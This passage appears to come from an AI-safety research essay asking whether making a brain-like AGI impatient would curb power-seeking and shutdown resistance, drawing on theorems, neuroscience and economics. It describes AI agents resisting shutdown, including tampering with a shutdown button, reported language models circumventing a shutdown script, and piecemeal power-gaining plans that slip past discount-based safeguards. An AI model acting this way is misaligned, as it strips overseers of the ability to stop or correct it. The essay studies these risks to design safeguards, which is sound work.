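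At γ = 0, the agent compares only the rewards of the states it could enter next. From the junction, these are shutdown and the entrances of the two rooms. If the rewards are random, each state has the highest reward a third of the time, so the agent shuts down in a third of cases. A fully patient agent shuts down in about 24%. The difference is small because this world has few options beyond the entrances.

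Impatience matters much more when the options are numerous and far away. Suppose an agent with random rewards has to choose between shutting down and going through a door to a corridor that leads to a thousand final states. A fully patient agent shuts down only if shutdown is the best of the 1,001 states, so it goes through the door 99.9% of the time. An agent with γ = 0 compares shutdown with only the first state behind the door, so it picks each half the time. For γ between 0 and 1, the probability of picking the door is almost exactly (1 + w)/2, where w is the discount weight of the final states as seen from the door. If the final states are one half-life beyond the door, the probability is 75%. If they are ten half-lives beyond it, the probability is 50.05%, so the thousand options barely affect the choice.

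Steep discounting can therefore remove an agent's incentive to pursue distant options, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to accept shutdown. Whether the agent accepts shutdown depends on what each choice offers in the short term.

Even patient agents do not always seek POWER. In another example, Turner and colleagues compare two positions with POWER of 3/4 and 2/3 at γ = 1. Going to the more powerful position is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is usually a detour. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the theory beyond perfect planners to many other decision-making procedures. This extension makes the theory more relevant to a brain-like AGI, which would not plan perfectly, but the theory still concerns what happens across many possible goals.

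### Local and global options

Computer experiments on gridworlds, simple maps on which an agent moves from cell to cell, show which kinds of POWER matter to agents with different discount factors. Each cell had a random reward, and the researchers averaged the results of optimal play over many sets of rewards. On a three-by-three grid, POWER was highest in the centre, where the agent could move in all four directions and reach any cell in at most two steps.

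In a maze, an agent with γ = 0.01 had about the same POWER at every junction, less in the corridors and least at the dead ends. Its location in the maze as a whole hardly affected its POWER, because only the adjacent cells mattered to it. One junction could be ten or more steps from the agent's highest-reward cell, while another was never more than seven steps away, but the agent had about equal POWER at both.

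With γ = 0.99, POWER concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze. The same pattern appeared on an irregular map of 220 cells. A patient agent benefits from being able to reach everything easily, while an impatient one benefits from having many choices close by.

This supports the worry that impatience changes which kinds of power an AI seeks but doesn't stop it from seeking power. An impatient AI would have little use for influence over next year's elections, but administrator access to the computer it is running on is more like a nearby junction, because the AI could benefit from it soon. The experiments are also weak evidence that patient agents are more likely to conflict with one another, since they would all want the same few central positions.

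### How much would an agent pay to stay on?

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves, under fairly modest assumptions, that an agent will try to prevent the button press if it prefers the button to remain unpressed, and will try to cause it if it prefers the button to be pressed.

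Useful agents can rarely be indifferent between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either life, and always prefers more facts when the length of life is the same. Thornley shows that the agent can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of a short life with a long one.

An agent might still leave the button alone because tampering takes time and energy. Thornley's Third Theorem is about whether this cost is enough to deter it. The theorem represents how well the agent achieves its goals at each step by a number, its utility, and makes four assumptions:

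- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- The agent is indifferent between two histories with the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown.
- For any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.

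The remaining condition is patience. The agent must sometimes be willing to give up utility now for a larger amount later, and sometimes refuse extra utility now because it would lose too much later.

The proof compares a history in which the agent is still running at some later step with the same history cut short by shutdown just before that step. If the agent prefers to keep running and is patient, it would like a third history even better, in which it gives up a little now and gains more at the later step. It therefore prefers this third history to shutdown, so it would accept a loss now in order to be running later. If it prefers shutdown, similar reasoning shows that it would accept a loss now to bring shutdown about. If it is indifferent, it would accept a loss now for either outcome, depending on the terms. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept now.

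Thornley illustrates this with the fact-finding agent. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, and that a step with no discoveries just before shutdown makes no difference to it. Then it would rather discover nothing at step 1 and 101 facts at step 2 than discover 50 facts at step 1 and shut down, so it will give up all 50 facts to prevent shutdown at step 2.

This takes very little patience. If the agent discounts exponentially, 101 facts at step 2 are worth 101γ facts at step 1, which is more than 50 as long as γ is above about 0.495, equivalent to a half-life of just under one step. An agent that acts once a second and has the original proposal's ten-minute half-life has a γ of about 0.9988, so it would give up 50 facts now for as few as 51 a second later. Thornley adds that an agent without even minimal patience would look to us as if it were "flailing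 wildly".

The theorem applies to this ten-minute agent, but the agent would give up only a limited amount of work to tamper with its shutdown button. Suppose it discovers facts at a steady rate, expects to go on forever unless someone shuts it down, and can't look for facts while it tampers. Its whole future is then worth about as much to it as 14 minutes of undiscounted work, and half of that value comes from the first ten minutes. So if it had to tamper right up to the moment of shutdown, it would do so only if this took less than ten minutes. If the shutdown were an hour away and it had to tamper immediately, it would spend at most 14 seconds on it. If the shutdown were a day away, it would spend less than a nanosecond.

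But an impatient agent told at noon that it will shut down at one o'clock may do nothing until 12:50 and then spend the remaining ten minutes trying to disable the button. Impatience would protect the designers only if there were no quick way to disable it. An agent with human-like hyperbolic discounting might be much worse, since it would accept any finite loss to avoid shutdown if it expected to run forever.

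Thornley considers training impatient agents a promising approach, but warns that the more impatient an agent is, the less useful it is, which matters to companies that want to sell its work. Thornley thinks the key question is whether people can make sure that tampering with the shutdown button always requires an agent to give up more than it is willing to.

Impatience might also make other safeguards more effective. Designers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident the dislike was general and strong enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training and then look for a new one, or it might find an opportunity good enough to outweigh the dislike. Both problems are worse with a patient agent, because it will put more effort into the search and has more to gain from tampering. A dislike worth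 20 minutes of work would stop the ten-minute agent from tampering, but not an otherwise identical agent with a half-life of a month.

### From theorems to predictions

Thorstad argues that the results of Turner and colleagues do not establish that AI agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree. The theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and an agent could want both in order to save whales or drink green tea. Disempowering humanity might even reduce the agent's options, since it would have fewer people to interact with.

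Thorstad also objects to counting shuffles. Suppose somebody values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that the first person could easily have turned out that way, because people don't get their values at random from their upbringing. An AI doesn't get its values at random from training either.

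A thought experiment called Dreamland makes the same point. Replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. If the network is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Designers could then make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which seems too easy. A sensible agent would presumably recognize that all the states in Dreamland are much alike, but in that case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do. (Dreamland would be no use against a fully impatient agent anyway, because such an agent would consider only the first state inside.)

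If Thorstad is right, the theorems are weak evidence that a patient AI would be dangerous and equally weak evidence that an impatient one would be safe. The proof that agents avoid shutdown stops working when γ is well below 1, but an agent can still avoid shutdown for reasons that don't depend on counting shuffles. For example, an AI that gets a reward every second for solving puzzles has a reason to keep running for the next second.

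Tarsney defends a limited version of the claim that power is useful for most goals. In this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose a strictly wider range over a narrower one, and is almost certain to choose it if it is wider in every direction. The agent may also accept some risk to get the wider range.

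Many real options can't be ranked this way. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. An agent that finds most outcomes nearly perfect mainly wants to avoid the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes dreadful wants to make the few good ones more likely. Power predicts choices more reliably when an agent could gain absolute or near-absolute power, because that would let it bring about almost any outcome it liked.

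Tarsney's agents care about final outcomes and do not discount, but we can roughly estimate what impatience would do to them. Suppose an agent's current prospects are halfway between the worst and the best outcomes. A successful grab for absolute power would give it the best outcome, and a failed one the worst. Without discounting, it would make the attempt if the chance of failure were below 50%. If the benefits of success arrived ten half-lives later but the costs of failure were immediate, it would make the attempt only if the chance of failure were below 0.1%. Impatience would therefore deter attempts that were both slow and risky, but would do little to deter those that were quick or almost certain to succeed.

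Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a different objection, this one to Thornley's result about agents that prefer to keep running. A dog may prefer eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, and still drop it when its owner says so. Likewise, an AI that would rather keep running may change its mind when people ask it to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on would have bad consequences, and an AI that cares about human preferences will also dislike ignoring it.

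An AI might accept shutdown because it cares about the consequences or because it dislikes ignoring requests, and impatience mainly weakens the first reason. If people ask an AI to shut down because its work will cause a disaster next year, a patient AI that cares about human welfare will take the warning seriously. An AI with a ten-minute half-life may believe the warning but not mind, because it gives practically no weight to events a year away. Its dislike of ignoring requests would still give it a reason to comply, since the disobedience happens now. Designers of an impatient AI would therefore have to rely more on its respect for instructions than on its concern about consequences.

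Thorstad also discusses a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about agents in situations they did not meet in training. When γ is high enough, a reward function that favours shutdown will no longer do so if the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training is equally likely to produce the original reward function or the swapped one. Thorstad finds this implausible, because an AI that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. The theorem also gives no reason to expect an impatient agent to resist shutdown if returning to the rewarding state takes too long.

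Another way to remove the incentive is to make agents neutral about how long they run. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds to choose at random between a shorter and a longer run, and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Thorstad objects that such an agent would choose the shorter run half the time even if the longer one offered a million more coins. An impatient agent would give up fewer coins, because it would extend its run when the extra coins were plentiful and close, but this would also make it less reliable about shutting down.

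The experiments Thorstad reviews involve very near-term goals. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the script and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of trials. A team at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions about how to comply eliminated the behaviour in the three models it tested, so the models may have misunderstood what people wanted. Either way, the next maths problem takes only minutes to finish, so discounting with a ten-minute half-life would leave most of the incentive to finish it.

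## Would discounting in a brain-like AGI reach its plans?

The calculations so far assume that if designers choose a ten-minute half-life, the finished AI will weigh its options with a ten-minute half-life. In textbook reinforcement learning, this is a safe assumption. The agent adjusts its value function V after every time step:

V(now) ← V(now) + α × [r + γV(next) − V(now)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and α sets how fast it learns. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, and engineers call the method temporal difference learning. Once the errors average zero, V(now) equals r + γV(next), so V is the usual discounted sum of rewards. A simple agent like this takes the future into account only through V, so lowering γ shortens every plan.

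A person deciding whether to train as a doctor imagines being one and finds the idea appealing or not, rather than working backwards from graduation in steps of a fraction of a second. If a brain-like AGI plans the same way, discounting affects its plans only if it changes how good imagined futures seem. Designers could put the discounting in the signal that trains the value function, in the evaluation of imagined outcomes, or in the reward function, and the choice greatly affects long-range plans.

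### Byrnes's long-term predictor

Byrnes's account of the value function starts with a circuit he calls a short-term predictor. It predicts what a signal will be a moment later, say, 0.3 seconds, and adjusts when the signal arrives. In his account, the brain has many of these, for heart rate, stress hormones and so on. The most important one estimates whether the current thought or situation is good or bad, and this estimate is the value function.

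A loop through the Steering Subsystem turns the short-term predictor into a long-term one. When something clearly good or bad happens, such as a stubbed toe, the Steering Subsystem sends a ground-truth signal, which Byrnes calls an override. The rest of the time, it sends back the predictor's latest prediction. The predictor treats this as the correct answer for 0.3 seconds ago, so any change in the prediction counts as an error in the earlier one.

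The predictor makes the smallest errors if its guess matches the next override and stays the same until that override comes. With enough experience it learns to do this, however late the override is. (If the next override is uncertain, it learns the average.) For example, somebody who feels cold thinks of a cosy sweater upstairs. The thirty-second walk upstairs doesn't make them any warmer, but the value function gives a high guess throughout, because the next override will be the pleasure of putting the sweater on.

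Byrnes calls this arrangement a switch, because the Steering Subsystem switches between its own signal and the predictor's output. Textbook value functions instead use summation, which adds up all future rewards. The two sometimes give the same answer, as in the Go program AlphaGo, which got only one reward per game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the next reward was also the sum of all the rewards. But we don't remember a toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20, and a switch explains this more naturally. Byrnes thinks the brain is much closer to a switch, though probably not exactly either. He also notes that each can behave like the other if the reward function depends on the value function's output.

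The difference affects how attractive power is. With summation, a patient agent values a thousand years in control far more than one day, because it adds up each day's rewards. With a pure switch, only the next reward counts, however long the supply lasts, so the enormous prizes in the earlier calculations become much smaller. But the switch also removes the penalty for waiting, since the guess is the same whether the next reward is ten seconds or ten years away.

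Byrnes leaves such a penalty out of the model for simplicity, but says that the brain may well use time-discounting.

### Concepts that last as long as the plan

Temporal difference learning is notoriously bad at handling long delays before a reward. The first attempt adds value only to the last step before the reward, and each further attempt extends that value back by one step. With steps of 0.3 seconds, a person learning this way would have to take about 10 million vacations before they could plan one a month ahead, but people can do this with far less experience.

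Byrnes attributes this to concepts in the predictor's input that stay active for a long time. Someone on a bus to a restaurant has the concept "I'm getting lunch" in mind ten minutes before eating, and still has it in mind while eating. When the food arrives, the predictor learns to associate that concept with food. The concept is also active on the bus, so the prediction on the next bus ride changes too, possibly after a single lunch.

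Explicit thought extends this to things that have never happened. In an example from Byrnes, a monster will bite your arm off tomorrow if you eat a jelly bean today. You wouldn't eat it, because thinking about tomorrow makes the plan seem bad now. Byrnes uses the example to argue that brains can plan ahead without adding up future rewards. The example also suggests that a value function can respond to a prize years away even if all its training came from rewards that arrived within seconds.

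What would happen if designers added a discount factor to this model? Suppose a concept is active for N steps before a reward R arrives, and nothing else in the predictor's input changes. The guess F must then be the same throughout, because the input is the same. At each step of the wait, the predictor compares F with the discounted value γF, which pulls the guess down. When the reward arrives, the predictor compares F with R, which pulls it up. The guess settles where these balance:

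N(1 − γ)F = R − F, which gives F = R / (1 + N(1 − γ)).

This is a hyperbolic curve, with k equal to 1 − γ per step, even though the designers specified an exponential discount. The table compares the two curves for a half-life of ten minutes and steps of 0.3 seconds.

| Delay | Weight with step-by-step discounting | Weight with one lasting concept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 day | about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | about 1/100 |
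| 1 year | about 10⁻¹⁵⁸³³ | about 1/36,000 |
| 10 years | about 10⁻¹⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰ | about 1/365,000 |

A factor of 365,000 is tiny compared with the 10³⁰ paperclips a takeover might produce, so a lasting concept could undo most of the protection the designers expected from a ten-minute half-life.

A real AGI would probably fall somewhere in between, because other parts of the predictor's input would change as the reward got closer. If the input always included the remaining waiting time, the predictor could learn a separate value for each delay, and those values would again follow the exponential curve. But the table assumes that the AGI has practised waiting for each delay. If it learned the concept "I'm getting more computing power" from ten-minute errands, it might give a ten-year plan the same 0.59 of the full value.

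Interruptions could weaken the discount further. Byrnes thinks the brain briefly stops this kind of learning when attention jumps to something unrelated, because remembering an appointment halfway through a maths problem is no evidence about whether the last step was a good idea. If discounting happens only while the predictor is learning, a plan would not be discounted for the time the AGI spends on other things. A ten-year project that occupied the AGI 1% of the time would be discounted only as much as one that took about five weeks of continuous attention.

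### Dopamine neurons discount at many rates

There is good evidence that the brain's learning signal includes discounting. On the standard view, dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in proportion to the prediction error, so when an unexpected cue predicts a reward, the burst of firing reflects the value of that reward. Experimenters can measure discounting by varying the delay between the cue and the reward.

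Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, did this with mice. Each of four smells was followed by a drop of water after a different delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Of the 50 dopamine neurons they analysed, some responded strongly only to the smell with the shortest delay, while the responses of others fell gradually as the delay increased. An exponential curve fitted individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one. The average discount factor was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives a half-life of 1.2 seconds for the average neuron and about 0.7 to 2.7 seconds for neurons within one standard deviation.

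In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past for about seven seconds before they got a reward. Some neurons fired more along the way and others fired less, and differences in their discount factors could explain the pattern. The discount factor averaged 0.42 per second over 90 neurons, which means a reward's value halved with every 0.8 seconds of delay. For the 43 neurons with data from both tasks, the discount factors estimated from each task correlated at 0.45, so the discount factor seems to be partly a property of the neuron.

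Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, also found a variety of discount factors among dopamine neurons in mice. Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the experiment. Four smells each signalled a fixed amount of water after a different delay (0, 1.5, 3 or 6 seconds), and a fifth signalled an unpredictable amount after 3 seconds. Some of the 43 neurons discounted steeply, while a few showed no measurable discounting. According to the paper's supplement, 29 of the neurons came from two of the six mice, so the exact spread may not be typical.

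Both teams then used the differences between neurons to work out what reward the mice were expecting. For example, suppose one neuron has a discount factor of 0.5 per second and another has 0.25. If a cue has a value of 2 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second, the reward must be two seconds away, because their discount weights differ by a factor of four only at that delay. Its size must be 8, since 8 × 0.5² = 2. With only the first neuron, you couldn't distinguish this from an immediate reward of 2.

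Masset and colleagues decoded the delay from the neurons' responses to the smells. Sousa and colleagues decoded both the delay and the amount of water from 450 milliseconds of activity. When the mice began licking earlier than usual, the decoded delay was shorter, so the mice may have been using similar information.

An AGI with many discount factors could therefore discount steeply in its learning signal without being impatient in its decisions. Once it has worked out a reward's timing and size, it can apply a different discount curve. In simulations by Masset and colleagues, agents with several exponential discount factors could reliably report the hyperbolic value of a reward, but agents with one could not. Sousa simulated a foraging mouse that could reweigh its options when it became hungry or had less time to forage. This flexibility has a limit, because at the average discount rate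 in the smell experiment, a reward one minute away has less than 10⁻¹⁵ of its full weight, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Averaging across neurons with different discount factors has a similar effect. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) modelled an agent as a collection of exponential discounters and found that the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically. For example, if the discount rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average weight at delay D is exactly 1/(1 + kD).

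At long delays, nearly all of this average comes from the most patient units. Suppose 999 units have a half-life of ten minutes and one has a half-life of ten years. The average weight of a reward ten years away is then 1/2,000, so the AGI would still wait for a reward more than 2,000 times as large as what it gives up. To prevent this, designers who copied this part of the brain would have to make every unit impatient. They would have no single γ to lower, since *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that, in rats, different regions of the striatum discount at systematically different rates.

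The experiments leave open whether brains can look more than a few seconds ahead. A neuron with a half-life of an hour would lose less than 0.2% of its response over a delay of 9.375 seconds, so it would appear not to discount at all. Discount rates also seem to adapt to the task. When Sousa and colleagues removed the longest delay, the neurons discounted more steeply, as they should if the brain devotes its limited capacity to the delays it encounters. Removing the shortest delay should have made them discount less steeply, but the change was not statistically significant.

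Some of the differences may not come from discounting. Kato and Morita (2025), in *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns*, argue that the gradual decay of learned values can explain why, in some regions but not others, dopamine rises as a predictable reward approaches. Such decay would be a kind of forgetting, and it needn't make an agent less interested in a distant reward that it thinks about often.

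### Impatience in the learning signal

Lowering γ in the learning signal mainly affects what the AGI learns from experience. Suppose it sometimes rents extra servers that bring a benefit only a month later. With a ten-minute half-life and no lasting concept to connect the two events, it would never develop a habit of renting servers for that benefit. But it may have learned from shorter jobs that having more servers brings reward within minutes. When it then imagines a ten-year plan that ends with it controlling most of the world's servers, its value function responds to the thought of having servers, and the ten-year delay may hardly affect that response.

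A low γ would still make the servers less attractive, because their learned value would include only the rewards they bring soon after the AGI gets them. In the earlier calculations, steep discounting in the learning signal would reduce the prize R but might have little effect on the delay T.

The AGI could eventually learn that plans with later results are worth less. However, it would learn this mostly from short plans, because few long ones would have finished. Designers would have to hope that it generalized from plans lasting minutes to plans lasting years, because they couldn't wait ten years to find out. Training on short tasks might therefore still produce an AGI that pursues long-term goals.

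### Impatience about imagined outcomes

To block an explicit ten-year plan, designers would do better to discount the imagined outcomes directly. Before the AGI compared its options, separate code would estimate the delay until each outcome and multiply the outcome's value by the exponential weight for that delay. With a ten-minute half-life, an outcome ten years away would have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵⁸⁰⁰⁰, whatever concepts the AGI used to think about it. The same code would make the AGI eat the jelly bean, since the monster is 144 half-lives away. An AGI with impatience only in its learning signal would probably not eat it.

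The difficult part is finding t, because a textbook agent receives each reward at a definite time step, but a thought like "being influential" has no date attached. The code would have to get a date from the AGI's learned model of the world, so if the AGI misjudged how long a plan would take, the code would apply the wrong discount.

The code would also have to distinguish goals from the steps towards them. A ten-year plan to gain power might start with getting a password this afternoon, and the AGI might already value passwords because they have been useful before. If the code discounted this step for only a few hours' delay, the AGI could carry out the plan one attractive step at a time without ever finding the whole plan attractive. To prevent this, designers would have to separate the value of the password itself from the value of what it might eventually lead to, but a learned value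 function may not keep the two apart.

Human impatience may also arise partly at this stage. Lee and colleagues, whose research is described in Nautilus' *Why Your Brain Isn't Into the Future*, attribute discounting at least partly to how abstractly we imagine the future. An AGI that could imagine the next decade as vividly as the next hour would lack this source of impatience. In *Beyond impulse control*, Kapetaniou and Soutschek challenge the usual view that patient choices depend mainly on restraining impulses, and reinterpret the brain activity involved. If patience depends on imagination as well as restraint, a more intelligent AGI might be more patient by default, and designers who wanted an impatient one would need to add explicit discounting.

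### Impatience in the reward function

Discounting has no obvious place in the reward function, because the AGI always receives a reward in the present. Designers could reward late results less, for example by halving a task's reward for every ten minutes the AGI takes. This would make the AGI hurry, but it wouldn't make it short-sighted. If it valued future tasks as much as the current one, it might spend years acquiring faster computers so that it could finish every later task sooner.

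In Byrnes's account, the reward function also responds to thoughts. Someone alone in bed can enjoy a laugh just by thinking of something funny. Similarly, an agent can get reward each time it thinks about a ten-year plan, and Approval Reward may often have this effect in humans. Discounting the plan's outcome wouldn't reduce this reward, because the agent gets it while thinking about the plan.

Designers could leave such rewards out, or they could make thoughts about the distant future unpleasant. If the unpleasantness were strong enough, it would deter the AGI from making explicit ten-year plans. But it might also train the AGI to think about the same plans in ways that the reward function didn't recognize.

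Byrnes's model also suggests a cruder method, a limit on how long the AGI can expect a reward that doesn't come. In his example of digestion, a predictor can start the production of digestive enzymes before a meal, but if no food arrives for a long time, the Steering Subsystem overrides it and stops production. (This means the predictor can't really anticipate an override however late it comes, because anticipating it too early causes a different override.)

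Byrnes suggests that a similar process cured the psychotherapist David Burns of his fear of heights. As a high school student, Burns stood terrified at the top of a ladder for about 15 minutes until the fear suddenly disappeared. Byrnes thinks the brainstem stopped accepting the prediction of danger because nothing was happening.

Designers could apply the same rule to the value function. If the AGI pursued a plan for an hour without any actual reward, the Steering Subsystem would send a negative signal, and the plan would lose its appeal. This would stop a ten-year plan that brought no reward until the end. But an AGI that gained power by running a profitable company might get some reward every few minutes for ten years, so the time limit would never apply.

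### How to tell the pictures apart

Neuroscientists could test the switch against summation with two smells, one followed three seconds later by a single drop of water and the other by the same drop and then several more. Dopamine neurons should respond equally to both smells if there is a pure switch, but more to the second if there is summation.

An experiment with monkeys suggests that dopamine neurons reflect a discounted sum of future rewards rather than only the next one. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a task with several steps, in which reward became more likely towards the end. The discounted sum was highest in the middle of the task, and dopamine responses closely matched the prediction errors that this sum implies. If the neurons had reflected only the next reward, with an unrewarded step counted as zero, the value should have kept rising to the end.

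Researchers can also test directly whether the learning signal discounts. When a prediction holds steady, V(next) equals V(now), so without discounting there should be no error. With discounting, the error is γV − V, which is negative and becomes more so as V increases. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that prolonged stimulation of certain cells in the striatum pushed the dopamine response below its normal level, and faster stimulation pushed it lower still. This supports discounting, at least in that circuit, so Byrnes's simplified model would need a discount factor to describe it.

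None of these experiments shows whether discounting affects explicit plans that last for years. Even over a few seconds, the link between neurons and behaviour is uncertain. Masset and colleagues found no correlation between a neuron's discount factor and how the mice licked while waiting for water, but licking may be a poor measure of patience because it isn't a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

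An AGI would be much easier to test, because researchers could read the output of its value function directly. They could train two copies on tasks lasting up to an hour, with the copies differing only in the γ of their learning signals. Each copy would then consider plans to get the same prize after an hour, a day, a year and ten years, and the researchers would compare the value of each plan with the value of getting the prize immediately.

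If the low-γ copy's values fell exponentially with delay out to ten years, discounting would have reached its explicit plans. A hyperbolic curve would suggest that lasting concepts had weakened the discount, or that the copy was combining several discount rates. If both copies gave the ten-year plan nearly the same relative value, the discounting would have affected only the learning signal. The researchers should also test each step of the plan separately, because an AGI that places no value on ruling the world in ten years may still value getting a password this afternoon.

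## How do impatient humans and animals come to pursue power over years?

No brain-like AGI exists to test, so the closest substitutes are humans and other animals, which learn from rewards, often discount them steeply and in some cases spend years gaining power. Impatient people accumulate somewhat less than patient ones, as we would expect if steep discounting kept a brain from pursuing distant goals. But animals that won't wait ten minutes for food still compete for rank over months, which we would not expect if it did.

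### How impatient are people?

Economists usually measure impatience by offering people a choice between some money soon and more money later. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual discount rates*, combined the results of many such experiments. They found signs that unintuitive results were less likely to get published, and after correcting for this they put the average discount rate at 33% a year. At that rate, a payment loses half its value with every two and a half years of delay. A payment due in 15 years keeps about 1/72 of its value, and one due in 40 years about 1/90,000.

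People also give extra weight to immediate rewards. A popular model, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, gives an immediate reward its full weight and multiplies every later reward by a constant β, on top of the usual exponential discount. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) estimates from 86 studies that β is 0.94 for money and 0.75 for other rewards. By these estimates, any delay cuts a reward's value by about 6% if it is money and 25% if it is something else, before the exponential discount.

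The kind of reward can matter far more than that. Rosati, Stevens and colleagues (2007), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, let volunteers choose between two pieces of a favourite snack immediately and six pieces after two minutes. They waited on only 19% of trials. When a new group chose between 20 cents immediately and 60 cents after two minutes, they waited on 57% of trials. Both groups also answered a questionnaire about larger, hypothetical sums. Their average discount rate implied that they would wait up to 172 days for $60 rather than take $20 immediately.

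So people who would rarely wait two minutes to triple a snack said they would wait months to triple a sum of money. This is partly because somebody waiting for the $60 can get on with their life, while the volunteers waiting for snacks had to sit there. But it is hard to describe human impatience with one number, as the original proposal does for an AI.

If we go by the money experiments, it is not very surprising that people pursue ambitions for decades. An exponential agent that discounts at 33% a year would wait up to 24 years for a prize a thousand times as large as what it gives up, and a hyperbolic agent might wait far longer. The snack experiment makes such ambition much harder to explain. It may also be the better comparison for a brain-like AGI, because the brain has a built-in reward for food but not for money.

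### Are animals as impatient as they look?

Animals seem far more impatient than people. According to *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys*, a reward typically loses half its value in one to five seconds for animals including rhesus monkeys, pigeons, rats and guppies.

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, suspected that the usual experiment makes animals look more impatient than they are. They first gave it to four rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey chose between two bars on a screen. Each bar's colour showed how much liquid the monkey would get, and its height showed the wait, up to six seconds. The monkeys' choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve with k between 0.38 and 0.77 per second, so a reward lost half its value in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds.

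However, every trial took the same total time, because the computer added a longer pause after the quicker reward. A monkey that didn't understand these pauses might have chosen the quicker reward to try to start the next trial sooner. It would then look impatient even if it was only trying to drink as much as possible per minute.

The same monkeys also played a foraging game. They could stay in a "patch", where each reward came after 0.6 seconds but was smaller than the last, or leave and wait between 4.8 and 12.8 seconds for a full one. An impatient monkey should stay too long, because leaving means a long wait. All four monkeys left much earlier than their measured discount rates predicted, and close to the moment that would earn the most liquid over time. A monkey's impatience in one task on a given day didn't predict its impatience in the other. Hayden's review *Time discounting and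 time preference in animals* (2016) extends the criticism and discusses other ways to measure self-control in animals.

The evidence from rats supports the critique less. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) kept the total time per reward in a foraging game at 15 seconds but moved three seconds of the delay from after the reward to before it. The rats left the patch about two rewards earlier. A rat that cared only about its rate of reward would have left at the same point as before. Another group of rats left sooner when the pause after each reward was longer, so they were not overlooking those pauses. A quasi-hyperbolic model fitted the rats' behaviour in both the foraging and intertemporal choice tasks, which suggests that at least some of their impatience is real.

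The standard experiments therefore probably exaggerate how impatient monkeys are, but no one in this dispute claims that monkeys plan a month ahead. The longest wait in Blanchard and Hayden's foraging game was under 13 seconds.

Apes can wait longer. Rosati and colleagues offered chimpanzees and bonobos two grape halves immediately or six after a delay, and adjusted the delay until the apes chose each option about equally often. That delay was 74 seconds for the bonobos and 123 seconds for the chimpanzees. When the delay was two minutes, the chimpanzees waited on 72% of trials, far more often than the human volunteers did. Yet humans build institutions that last for centuries and chimpanzees don't, so patience about food can't explain the difference.

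### Do patient people end up with more?

The best evidence that patience helps people accumulate resources comes from a Danish study, *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (Epper, Fehr and colleagues, 2020). The researchers invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen when they were seven, and 3,620 completed an online experiment in February 2015. Participants started each round with ten blocks of points, worth real money in eight weeks, and could postpone any of them for another eight weeks in return for 5% to 25% more. The researchers ranked people by how much they postponed and looked up their wealth in official records.

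In every year from 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average six to seven percentiles higher in wealth among people their age than the least patient third. The difference in average wealth was about 215,000 kroner ($33,000), roughly half the median person's wealth. Patience predicted a person's rank about as well as education did, and about half as well as their parents' wealth did.

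It's hard to say how much of this difference patience causes, because researchers can't assign patience at random. Wealth could also make people patient, since someone short of cash this month has a good reason to take the earlier payment. But a temporary shortage couldn't explain a difference that lasted 15 years. When Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 other variables, including income, school grades and parental wealth, three-quarters of the association remained. They also used an older survey, in which 2,548 people born between 1952 and 1955 answered a question about time discounting when they were 18 to 21. Their answers predicted their wealth about 30 years later.

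Patience therefore probably increases wealth, at least partly because patient people save more, although Epper and colleagues call their evidence on saving suggestive. The association between patience and wealth almost vanished among people with the least wealth, perhaps because impatient people who have used up their credit can't get any poorer by borrowing. At the 95th percentile of wealth, the association was about three times its average size. If the pattern extends to an AI, impatience would make the most difference when the AI already had a lot to invest.

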